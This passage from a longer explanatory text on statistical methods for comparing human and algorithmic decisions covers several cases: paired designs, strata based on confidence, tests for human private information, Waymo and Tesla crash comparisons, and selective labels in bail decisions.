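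n ≈ 7.85 × v / d²

where *d* is the difference in error rates, here 0.05, and *v* measures how much chance variation each case adds. The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen power and level.

If each decider judges a separate set of cases, *v* is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.2875, and each needs about 900 cases. If both judge the same cases, the luck of drawing hard or easy ones affects them equally and cancels out. In the table, only the machine is wrong on 10% of cases and only the human on 5%, so *v* falls to 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.1475. The standard formula for paired data, which is slightly stricter than the rough one above, then gives about 470 cases. The office has to gather 470 applications and 940 verdicts, instead of 1,800 of each.

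There is a further saving when verdicts are yes-or-no. Since only disagreements can separate the two, the office can find out who is better from the outcomes of just the 70 or so disagreements among the 470 cases. (It needs the others if it also wants to know how good either of them is.)

Pairing reduces the number of verdicts needed only if the human and the system make many of the same mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, each would still have to judge about 900 cases, though they would be the same 900. If they never erred on the same case, the figure would rise to about 1,100. An office that doesn't know how far the errors overlap can run a small pilot and count the shared ones.

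### Choosing the strata

The most obvious way to group cases is by kind, such as routine and unusual applications. This works well if the difference between the kinds affects one decider more than the other. A grouping is less useful for dividing the work if the harder cases are equally harder for both.

The machine's confidence often separates the two better. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 image-recognition programs with three sets of human labels on 10,000 small photographs of things like cats, trucks and birds. Every program was more accurate overall (84.5% to 90.0%) than every set of human labels (81.9% to 82.8%), but humans were more accurate on the images where the programs had low confidence. The programs' accuracy rose steeply with their confidence, while human accuracy barely changed.

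When Liu and colleagues instead sorted the images by how hard people found them, measured by response time and disagreement, both humans and programs did worse on the hard ones. Such measures can be used only after people have judged the case.

A machine can give a wrong answer a high confidence score when a case is unlike its training data, so novelty is worth recording separately. For example, the office could mark applications that depend on a law passed after the training data ended. Upgrading the machine can also change which cases get low confidence scores, so the office then has to rebuild the strata based on confidence and compare again.

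The most serious mistake in grouping cases is to group them by something the deciders themselves influence. Jang (2026) ran into this in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which compares crashes of automated cars and human drivers in American federal data. Counting a crash as serious whenever a vehicle was towed inflates the automated cars' total, because fleet operators also tow an automated car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage. The data contained 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed, and 159 after which the other vehicle was. When any tow counted, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of the automated cars' serious crashes as of the human drivers'. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, the automated cars had no serious reversing crashes.

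Another mistake is to pick the groups after seeing the results. If the human and the machine are equally good in all 20 groups, and the office tests each group at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding a "significant" winner in at least one. The office should either fix the groups beforehand or search for them in one part of the data and test them in another.

Finally, groups can be too small. With 100 unusual applications instead of 500, the office would expect about 15 disagreements, with the human right in 10 of them. If the human and the system were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur three times in ten. Merging small groups gives more reliable estimates, but it may combine cases that aren't alike.

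### Differences hidden inside a stratum

In the office's original records, the machine judged 1,000 unusual applications and got 20% of them wrong. Suppose that all 1,000 were mild, because staff kept the severe ones for themselves, and that half of all 5,000 unusual applications are severe. The machine has then never judged a severe case, so its error rate on severe cases could be anything from 0% to 100%. Its error rate on all unusual applications could be as low as 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0% = 10%, or as high as 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 100% = 60%.

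The human's error rate is much less uncertain. The human made 600 errors on 4,000 applications, which included every severe case, and did not handle the 1,000 mild cases that went to the machine. The human's error rate on mild cases cannot exceed 40%, because at that rate they would account for all 600 errors. The missing cases would therefore add between 0 and 400 errors, which puts the human's rate on all unusual applications between 12% and 20%. The machine's rate might be lower than the human's or far higher.

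Re-weighting can't fix this, because standardisation needs each decider to have judged some cases of every kind, and the machine has judged no severe ones. Another year of mild cases wouldn't help, but shadow verdicts from the machine on 200 severe applications would. If the machine got 30% of those wrong, its error rate on all unusual applications would be about 25%, give or take three or four percentage points.

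Shadow verdicts help even if nobody has thought to record severity. In a random sample of all unusual applications, about half will be severe, and both deciders will judge the same applications. The comparison is then fair for the group as a whole, although the office still won't know to treat the severe ones differently from the rest.

### Testing whether the human knows something the machine does not

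Severity may be obvious to a person who reads the letter attached to an application but missing from the fields the machine uses. Facts like this, available to the human but not to the machine, are the human's *private information*. Rohan Alur and co-authors at MIT and Yale developed a test for private information that doesn't require anyone to list the facts.

Any algorithm must treat patients with identical records alike. If a doctor's decisions still track which of these patients become seriously ill, the doctor must be using information outside the record. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) turns this into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that, given the recorded facts *x*, the human's verdict *h* carries no information about the outcome *y*.

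Few real cases match exactly, however. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which rates risk from only nine facts about each patient. Even so, when the researchers grouped 2,893 of the patients by identical values, they got 669 groups, most with just a handful of people. Testing each group at the 5% level would produce about 33 false findings by chance.

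Their solution is to group cases that no algorithm *in a chosen class* can tell apart, even if the records differ. A group *S* qualifies if, for every algorithm *f* in the class,

|Cov( f(x), y | x in S )| ≤ α

where α is a small number. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Within such a group, then, none of the available algorithms is much use for picking out the patients who will become seriously ill. To form the groups, a program starts with a rough prediction of each patient's risk. Among patients with similar predictions, it looks for an algorithm in the class that would improve them, makes the improvement, and repeats until nothing in the class helps much. Patients with similar final predictions form a group.

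If the human's verdicts still correlate with the outcomes within a group, the human is adding information that no algorithm in the class can supply. Alur and colleagues also prove that adjusting the prediction within a group for the human's verdict gives a lower mean squared error than any algorithm in the class, by at least 4 × Cov(*h*, *y*)², minus an allowance of 2α. When α is zero, a covariance of 0.1 guarantees an improvement of at least 0.04.

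For the emergency patients, the researchers chose the class of all decision trees up to three questions deep, which reduced the 669 groups to seven. In the 724 patients they had held back, the doctors' decisions were still correlated with the outcomes within the groups, most strongly in one of them.

The averages did not show this. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% needed urgent treatment, died or had to return after being sent home. Their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and admitted 98% of the patients who needed it, compared with the doctors' 99%. Adding the doctors' verdicts to the predictions for all patients lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

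Alur and colleagues then tested rules that admit everyone in a group, discharge everyone or leave the group to the doctor. One rule leaves a single group to the doctor and automates 86% of decisions. Among patients who didn't need admission, it cuts the share admitted from 77.0% to 53.6%. But it catches only 97.4% of those who did need it, and clinical guidelines call for at least 99%.

A second application, in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), compared radiologists with eight leading algorithms at diagnosing a partly or fully collapsed lung from 500 chest X-rays. Overall, radiologists and algorithms performed about equally well. But on 148 of the X-rays all eight algorithms answered "collapsed", so none could tell the patients in that group apart. Three radiologists could, to some extent. They correctly cleared 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0% of the healthy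 patients in the group, while recognising 84.0%, 72.6% and 93.4% of the sick ones.

However, radiologists can have useful information without making fewer errors. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients were sick and 42 were healthy, so the algorithms were right 106 times. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 healthy patients but missed 17 sick ones, and was right 107 times. The other two were right 97 and 107 times. If a missed collapse does more harm than a false alarm, letting any of the three decide these cases would make outcomes worse. Their opinions would be more useful as one input to a combined prediction. The diagnoses counted as correct were the majority view of five other radiologists, so the test may partly measure how much radiologists agree with their colleagues.

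The result depends on the class of algorithms. If the class is too simple, the test will attribute to human knowledge what a better algorithm could have extracted from the same record. The radiologists in the X-ray study saw only the image, so they had no private facts and must have read it differently from the algorithms. The test also assumes that the decision doesn't change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose actions are meant to change how students do. In that setting, a link between an adviser's actions and students' later results is necessary but not sufficient to show that the adviser picks the right students to help, because the help itself may have improved the results.

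### Automated and human driving

The largest public comparison of humans and machines concerns driving, where pairing is impossible because a person and a machine never drive the same car down the same street at the same moment. Researchers therefore have to rely entirely on strata and standardisation. The two companies with the most data, Waymo and Tesla, also show how much the choice of comparison matters.

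Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. The main independent study of their crashes is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The researchers first had to make the crashes comparable, because automated-car companies have had to report even a scraped undercarriage to the federal government, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes. After removing duplicates and irrelevant incidents, the researchers judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

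Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, according to Jacobs in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. How much lower this is than the human rate depends on which human rate is used. According to Waymo, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, which makes Waymo's rate only 33% lower. But most crashes involve more than one vehicle, and a fleet's record counts each of its own cars that crashes. The matching national figure is therefore 3.3 crashed *vehicles* per million miles, which makes Waymo's rate 61% lower. That figure includes freeways, which are safer per mile and which Waymo did not use in those years. On comparable roads in Waymo's four cities, the human rate was 4.06, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

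The gap varied by city. IIHS found reductions of 35% in San Francisco, 71% in Los Angeles and 76% in Phoenix, while in Austin Waymo crashed 4% more often than people did. Austin is an example of a stratum that is too small. Collision Repair Mag reports that it covers only about 555,000 miles. Even at the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one crash more or fewer would have changed the result by tens of percentage points.

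Waymo's own figures are more recent, running to June 2026, and cover crashes on surface streets in which anyone reported an injury. The last column below is the human rate in each city multiplied by the miles Waymo drove there.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Crashes expected of humans over Waymo's miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 180 |
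| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 553 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 167 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 68 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 56 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 |

This is standardisation on real data. The human rate of 3.77 is how often people would crash if they divided their driving among the five cities as Waymo does. On that basis, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes. Its rate is lower in every city, so weighting the cities differently could not reverse the result. With any weighting, the reduction would fall between 65%, as in Los Angeles, and 90%, as in San Francisco. IIHS, using earlier data and its own methods, found 81% fewer injury crashes.

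People also crash more often in a city's dense districts than in its quiet ones. According to release notes from Waymo (2025), the company began adjusting the human crash rates in 2024 for where in each city its cars drive. It cannot yet adjust for the time of day, because the data on how far people drive are annual averages. Differences in speed may also matter. Jacobs reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human crashes. This suggests that Waymo drives more on slow streets than people do, but the same pattern would appear if its cars were especially good at avoiding crashes on fast streets. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on miles driven at each speed limit.

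Two features of the injury figures make Waymo look somewhat better than it should. The company raises the human rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo's cars also often travel with nobody inside to injure. In the federal data, Jang found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passenger. Someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones, and empty cars explained about 42% of that gap. Airbag deployments should depend less on who is aboard, and Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, without any correction for under-reporting.

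Critics also object that the average human driver is too easy a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober drivers would be valuable, but says nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance claims do allow a comparison with people driving newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. The reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with people driving the latest generation of cars.

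All this evidence applies to the kind of driving Waymo has done. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, have calculated separate human crash rates for freeways so that future comparisons can treat freeways as their own stratum.

Tesla's figures change much more when the comparison is fairer. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, steers and brakes while a human driver watches and can take over. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives Tesla's October 2026 figures for North America, which cover the previous twelve months.

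| | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD engaged | 6,006,200 |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2,031,221 |
| Estimated American average | 660,164 |

Tesla advertises that its cars using FSD go nine times as far between major collisions as the average American car. But Teslas driven by hand go three times as far as the average car, which leaves a factor of three for FSD. In Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, 11 traffic-safety researchers reviewed the company's method, and ten called the result misleading marketing. They objected that Tesla compares its cars with much older ones, and its airbag-triggering crashes with a federal rate that includes milder crashes. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, likewise concludes that the fine print undermines all of the headline claims. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*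 (2026) suggests that hand-driven Teslas are the fairer comparison.

Even the factor of three, a reduction of 66%, combines results from different types of road. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for regulators, compares FSD with hand-driven Teslas on each class of road during 2025. EV Wire lists the dashboard's reductions as 40% on local streets, 45% on highways, 50% on urban roads and 69% on arterial roads. If FSD and human drivers covered the same mix of roads, the overall reduction would reach 66% only if arterial roads dominated that mix. The system may have improved since 2025, but part of the 66% probably reflects where drivers choose to switch it on. They may also choose by weather or traffic, which a breakdown by road would not show.

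The mix of roads has inflated Tesla's safety figures before. In Tesla's published crash rates, cars using Autopilot, its earlier driver-assistance system, appeared to crash 43% less often than Teslas with only simpler safety features. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, adjusted those rates for the larger share of Autopilot driving that took place on freeways, and the reduction fell to 10%.

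The pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, also notes that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. Motorhead argues from federal crash reports that the system has become less safe. But more city driving would raise the overall crash rate by itself, so this argument also needs separate rates for each kind of road.

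Some of the criticism of Tesla relies on comparisons as crude as the company's own. Tesla runs a small robotaxi service in Austin, which reported 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles up to February 2026. Electrek puts that at about four times the human rate in similar conditions. But that count includes every crash reported under the federal rules for automated cars, and IIHS found that only 22% of such crashes were serious enough for a person to have called the police. If the same share applied in Austin, Tesla would have had about three comparable crashes, or 3.8 per million miles, close to the 4.06 for human drivers. The true share is probably higher, because a 2025 rule change removed many of the most minor incidents from the reports.

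## When the decision hides the outcome

To compare human and machine decisions, we need to know who was right when they disagreed. An office can usually find out, with enough effort, whether it should have approved an application, but a court that jails a defendant before trial can't find out whether that person would have skipped the hearing or committed a crime, because jail prevented both. This is called the *selective labels* problem, because the label, or recorded outcome, exists only for cases decided in a particular way.

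When a judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out how the defendant would have behaved. The opposite disagreement doesn't cause this problem, because the released defendant's behaviour shows whether the judge or the algorithm was right. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the same asymmetry as a graduate student, while advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed how a system stricter than the loan officers would have done, but not what would have happened if the system had accepted applicants the officers refused.

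### A judge, an algorithm and 1,000 defendants

In an invented example, a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 700. Of those, 126 (18%) commit an offence or miss court, which counts here as a failure. An algorithm scores the same 1,000 people for risk. The court wants to know how many failures there would have been if the judge had instead released the 700 with the lowest scores.

| | Judge released | Judge detained |
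|---|---|---|
| Algorithm would release | 600 people, 90 failures | 100 people, outcome unknown |
| Algorithm would detain | 100 people, 36 failures | 200 people, outcome unknown |

If all 100 people in the top right-hand cell would have behaved well, the algorithm's failure rate is 90 out of 700, or 12.9%. If all of them would have failed, it is 190 out of 700, or 27.1%. These two figures are *bounds*, the lowest and highest values that the data allow. The judge's failure rate of 18% falls between them, so we can't tell from the records whether the judge or the algorithm is better.

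Only the disagreements matter, and each side would release 100 people whom the other would detain. The judge's 100 produced 36 failures, so the algorithm is better if fewer than 36 of its 100 would have failed. As D'Amour explains, the gap between the bounds depends on the share of cases that the algorithm would accept and the human refused, so collecting another 10,000 cases would not narrow it.

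Among the low-scoring defendants whom the judge released, 15% failed. We can assume the same rate for the 100 whom the judge detained only if the judge picked them for reasons unrelated to their risk. If the judge detained them because of something missing from the algorithm's data, such as a threat against a witness, their true rate is higher, and assuming 15% makes the algorithm look better than it is. If the judge was swayed by something irrelevant, their rate might be 15% or lower. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that regulators face the same difficulty. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but an accuracy figure computed only from observed outcomes may leave out the cases that matter most.

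Other judges can supply the missing information. If the court assigns defendants to judges more or less at random, more lenient judges see the same kinds of people as the first judge. Suppose that these lenient judges release nearly everyone the algorithm rates among the safest 700 in 1,000, and that 110 of every 700 fail. People like the first judge's 600 account for 90 of those failures, so the other 100 must account for the remaining 20, a rate of 20%. The algorithm's failure rate is then 110 out of 700, or 15.7%, which is lower than the judge's 18%.

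### Comparing at equal release rates

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named the problem and proposed a method called *contraction*, which also relies on differences between human deciders. It starts with the most lenient decider, say a judge who released 900 of 1,000 defendants. The algorithm removes the 200 it rates riskiest, leaving 700 people whose outcomes are all known. The researchers compare this group's failures with those of the people released by a stricter judge, who released 700 of 1,000 similar defendants. The comparison is slightly inexact because the lenient judge has already detained 100 people, some of whom the algorithm might have released. This matters less the more lenient that judge is.

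Kleinberg and co-authors made a similar comparison in an influential 2018 study of bail and found that an algorithm could do substantially better than judges working alone. Both studies compared humans and algorithms that released the same share of defendants.

That share has to be held equal because a low failure rate can come from caution as easily as from skill. Suppose the algorithm's failure rate would be 12% if it released the 500 of 1,000 defendants it ranked safest, and 19% if it released the safest 900. One judge releases 500 people and 14% fail. Another releases 900 and 18% fail. The first judge has the lower failure rate but is worse than the algorithm at choosing 500 people, while the second is better than the algorithm at choosing 900. A judge who ranked defendants by risk just as the algorithm does, but wanted to release more or fewer of them, would match its failure rate once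 both released the same number.

Equal release rates also let us compare the judge and the algorithm without deciding how bad each kind of error is. In the first example, each releases 700 people. The judge's 700 include 126 who fail and 574 who don't, while the algorithm's include 110 who fail and 590 who don't. The algorithm therefore releases 16 fewer people who fail and detains 16 fewer who wouldn't have failed. It does better on both public safety and liberty, so it is the better choice whatever weight a court gives each. The comparison doesn't determine how many people the court *should* release, which does depend on those weights.

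### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) used this approach in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* to test whether judges improve on an algorithm when they override it. The study covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. It was published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, and the 2023 working paper gives the details.

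For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, which was held by video link from the jail and usually lasted less than five minutes. The researchers could therefore see most of what the judges had seen, including facts the algorithm ignored, such as the details of the charge and whether the defendant was homeless.

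The measure for each judge is

Δ = (misconduct rate among the people the judge released) − (misconduct rate the algorithm would have had at the same release rate)

where misconduct means missing court or being arrested again before the case ended. A positive Δ means that the judge's discretion made matters worse. The first term comes straight from the records, but the second includes people whom the judges detained.

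To estimate the second term, Angelova and colleagues take everyone whose score falls below some cut-off. Each judge saw a nearly random sample of these people and released a certain share of them. The researchers plot that share against the misconduct rate among those released, with one point per judge, and fit a straight line through the points. The line's height at a release rate of 100%, where no outcome would be hidden, estimates the misconduct rate if the court had released everyone below the cut-off. They repeat this at different cut-offs to estimate how the algorithm would have done at release rates from just under 70% to 100%. Many judges released a large majority of the low-scoring defendants, so the line usually doesn't have to extend far beyond the data.

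The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The misconduct rate would have been an estimated 13.8% if the court had released the 84.5% of defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, and 14.7% if it had released everyone. Comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, Angelova and colleagues conclude that the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

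They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than chance. A court that released defendants by lottery would have a misconduct rate of about 14.7%, however many it released, because those released would be a random sample of all defendants. The judges' rate was higher, at 15.9%. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that only about 9% of the defendants the judges detained would have committed misconduct if released, so the judges were on the whole detaining the safer defendants.

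This finding is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The 14.7% has a standard error of one point, so the true figure could easily be 16.7%. In that case about a fifth of the detained people would have committed misconduct, and the average judge would have done better than the lottery. The 69% also has a large standard error, at 14 points. The algorithm's 13.8% has a standard error of 0.8 points, so it would be below the judges' 15.9% even at the top of the usual margin of error.

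Angelova and colleagues point out that the court could have lowered its misconduct *rate* by releasing everyone, even though the amount of misconduct would have risen. According to their figures, the court would have released about 1,950 more people a year, and roughly 170 of them would have missed court or been arrested again. Whether the liberty of the other 1,780 justifies that additional misconduct is a question about how many people to release, which the comparison at equal release rates does not answer.

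### What the better judges did differently

The 10% figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so the data are consistent with no judge beating the algorithm. There is better evidence that the judges really differ from each other. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half to see whether the differences persisted, which they would not if they were due to luck. Judges predicted from the earlier half to be one point worse than the algorithm were, on average, 0.69 points worse in the later half.

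To study the differences, they sorted the judges into two groups. The lower group contains those with at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, and the higher group contains everyone else. The higher group therefore probably includes some judges who are slightly worse than the algorithm. As a group, its misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, against 3.5 points above it for the lower group. (Sorting judges by their results tends to exaggerate such gaps.)

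The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for people with similar recorded facts. Only a background in law enforcement predicted which group a judge belonged to, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the higher group. Experience, sex, race, party and legal training did not predict it.

The researchers then trained a program to predict each group's release decisions from the same facts the algorithm used. If the judges had followed these predicted decisions, the two groups would have had almost identical misconduct rates, both slightly above the algorithm's. The higher group's actual decisions were better than its predicted ones, while the lower group's were worse. The difference between the groups must therefore come from the judges' private information or how they used it.

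Some of it was in the risk reports. Compared with the higher group, judges in the lower group were less willing to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicts risk well. They were more willing to release people with officially noted aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct.

They were also swayed by other people's cases. Sometimes a judge saw a defendant who had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while out on bail. Usually a different judge had released that person. Over the next four shifts, the lower group's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the higher group's hardly changed. Misconduct among those released did not fall noticeably, so the extra caution seems to have achieved little. In a survey of 28 of the judges, which NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion,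 and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) summarises, the lower group attached more importance to demographic facts such as race, and the higher group to drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail.

These results suggest that a court should not give all its judges the same freedom to override. But a court would find it hard to set that freedom judge by judge, because Angelova and colleagues say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show how well each one performs.

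### How far to trust the comparison

The method depends first on judges receiving similar defendants. The court ran around the clock, every day, with judges on a rota, so a defendant's judge depended mainly on the time of arrest. Within the same shift and period, defendants' recorded characteristics did not differ noticeably between judges. However, a core group of judges worked the day shifts, while others covered nights and weekends. To compare judges who worked at different times, the researchers adjusted for the time of the shift, assuming that it affects every judge's release and misconduct rates by the same amount. They got similar results without this adjustment.

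The extrapolation is a bigger step, and the alternatives show how much the result depends on it. Without using the assignment of judges, one can only assume the best or the worst about every detained person, which puts the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues also tried extending the line at each cut-off only as far as the most lenient judge, and assuming the best or worst about the few people whom even that judge detained. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. This is their most persuasive check, because it doesn't rely on the line beyond the range of the data.

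Many studies of this kind assume that judges differ only in strictness, so that a stricter judge detains everyone a more lenient one would, and others too. Differences in skill can violate this assumption. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with 1,000 people accused of negligence, 600 of whom were negligent. The most accurate judge finds 570 of the negligent and 20 of the innocent liable, or 59% of the accused. The least accurate finds 330 and 180 liable, or 51%. A researcher who looked only at the totals would call the first judge harsher, although that judge finds far fewer innocent people liable. A study that used the two judges to measure the effect of a liability finding could therefore reach a false conclusion.

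Angelova and colleagues have to assume that the relation between release rates and misconduct across judges continues in the same way up to a release rate of 100%, but not that judges are equally skilled. It helps that skill matters less as the release rate nears 100%, since a judge who releases everybody isn't choosing whom to release.

The comparison also assumes that a released person behaves the same way whichever judge released them, which the study's own findings give some reason to doubt. For people with the same risk score, judges in the higher group were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions, such as treatment, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. Judges in the lower group relied more on cash bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, some judges in the higher group may have been better at helping defendants than at predicting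 what they would do. That would still be a reason to keep those judges involved, but a court could get the same benefit by letting the algorithm choose whom to release and the judge choose the conditions.

Cash bail also complicates what a release means. The judge sets an amount, and the defendant either pays it or stays in jail, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes. Some outcomes are therefore hidden because the defendant could not afford bail, whatever the judge thought of the risk. Angelova and colleagues count people who could not pay as detained.

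Finally, judges may be trying to do more than keep misconduct low. The law in this city is unusually clear that bail judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, but the researchers still checked whether judges might have a narrower or different aim. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and levels of education, and at more and less serious charges, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. About a third of the judges treated white and non-white defendants more equally than the algorithm would have, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so trading accuracy for fairness does not explain the other judges' poor results.

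These checks don't cover the judge's own interests. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by the economist Alex Albright, compares bail decisions made with and without an explicit recommendation. A recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may, for instance, expect less blame if the release goes wrong. A judge who detains harmless people to avoid blame would look unskilled in the study by Angelova and colleagues, and training in predicting risk wouldn't help.

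The same comparison would be less fair to judges in courts where they may lawfully weigh other things, such as a defendant's job or children. Angelova and colleagues note that this is true of sentencing, because the law gives judges several aims and the algorithms usually predict outcomes relevant to only some of them.

### Where else outcomes go missing

Lenders learn whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan. Employers and universities see the performance only of people they accept. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how an algorithm that learns from its own decisions can get stuck as a result. In one of its examples, the model accepts only one type of applicant and everyone it accepts turns out well, so the data can't reveal a mistake about the people it rejects.

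Doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients they decide to test. This verification bias kept the doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model from learning. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which concerns predicting heart attacks and related emergencies from electrocardiograms, traces the statistical study of the bias back to 1983. The closest medical parallel to the bail problem is the decision to withdraw life support. If doctors withdraw treatment from a comatose patient, nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores predictions against the real outcome where there is one, and against experts' estimates of what would have happened where there isn't. Those estimates may share the errors of the doctors who withdrew treatment.

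The problem does not arise when the outcome appears whatever anyone decides. A tennis ball lands in or out regardless of the call, and a storm follows its course whatever the forecast. When the decision conceals a fact that already exists, extra tests can reveal it, though they cost money and may carry risks. A tumour is there whether or not the doctor orders a biopsy, and an insurer can reopen a random sample of the claims it denied. Extra tests can't help with bail, loans or hiring, where the outcome would have existed only if the decision had gone the other way. But if a machine would only ever be stricter than the people it replaces, existing records show both how many failures it would prevent and how many more harmless people it would turn away, because everyone in both groups had been accepted.

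Comparing deciders works only if some of them choose differently. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) discusses cases where none do, and uses data from an American child abuse hotline. Call workers there decide which reports a social worker should investigate. If every worker dismisses a certain kind of report, nobody visits those families, so there are no cases to show what a visit would have found. Courts have the same gap if no judge ever releases a certain kind of defendant. A straight line fitted to other cases will still give an estimate for these people, but there will be no data on similar cases to support it.

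De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating such unanimity as evidence. They train their algorithm on experts' decisions where the experts reliably agree, and on recorded outcomes elsewhere. This also helps with a second weakness of the hotline data. The existing algorithms predict whether a child will be placed in foster care, while call workers are trying to find any child at risk, including those the agency could help at home. If foster placement is the only measure, a worker who sends help to such a child's family appears to have raised a false alarm. But experts can also agree because they share a mistake or a prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from the data alone whether agreement reflects shared knowledge or shared error, unless one assumes that the experts care only about the recorded outcome.

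## Letting chance or a threshold settle who decides

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang could compare judges with an algorithm only because a rota happened to give different judges similar defendants. An organisation that plans ahead can create similar groups by assigning cases at random to the human or the machine. Random assignment does not depend on the facts of a case, including those that nobody recorded, so the two groups differ only by chance, and chance matters less as the number of cases grows.

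### What to randomise

The most direct design randomises who decides, which is necessary only when the human and the machine disagree. In the invented court of the previous section, the judge and the algorithm would each release 100 people whom the other would detain. Suppose the court tosses a coin for each of those 200 people to settle whose decision applies. It would then release about 50 of the people the algorithm chose and 50 of those the judge chose. If 10 of the first group fail and 18 of the second, the failure rates are 20% and 36%. With so few people, the gap of 16 points could be due to luck, since its standard error is almost 9 points. Unlike with ordinary records, however, more cases would reduce the uncertainty.

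Many laws require a judge or a doctor to make the final decision, and letting a coin toss choose between human and machine would release some people whom a judge considers dangerous. A milder design leaves every decision to the human and randomises only whether the human sees the machine's advice. This measures what the advice adds to human judgement, but not whether the machine would do better alone.

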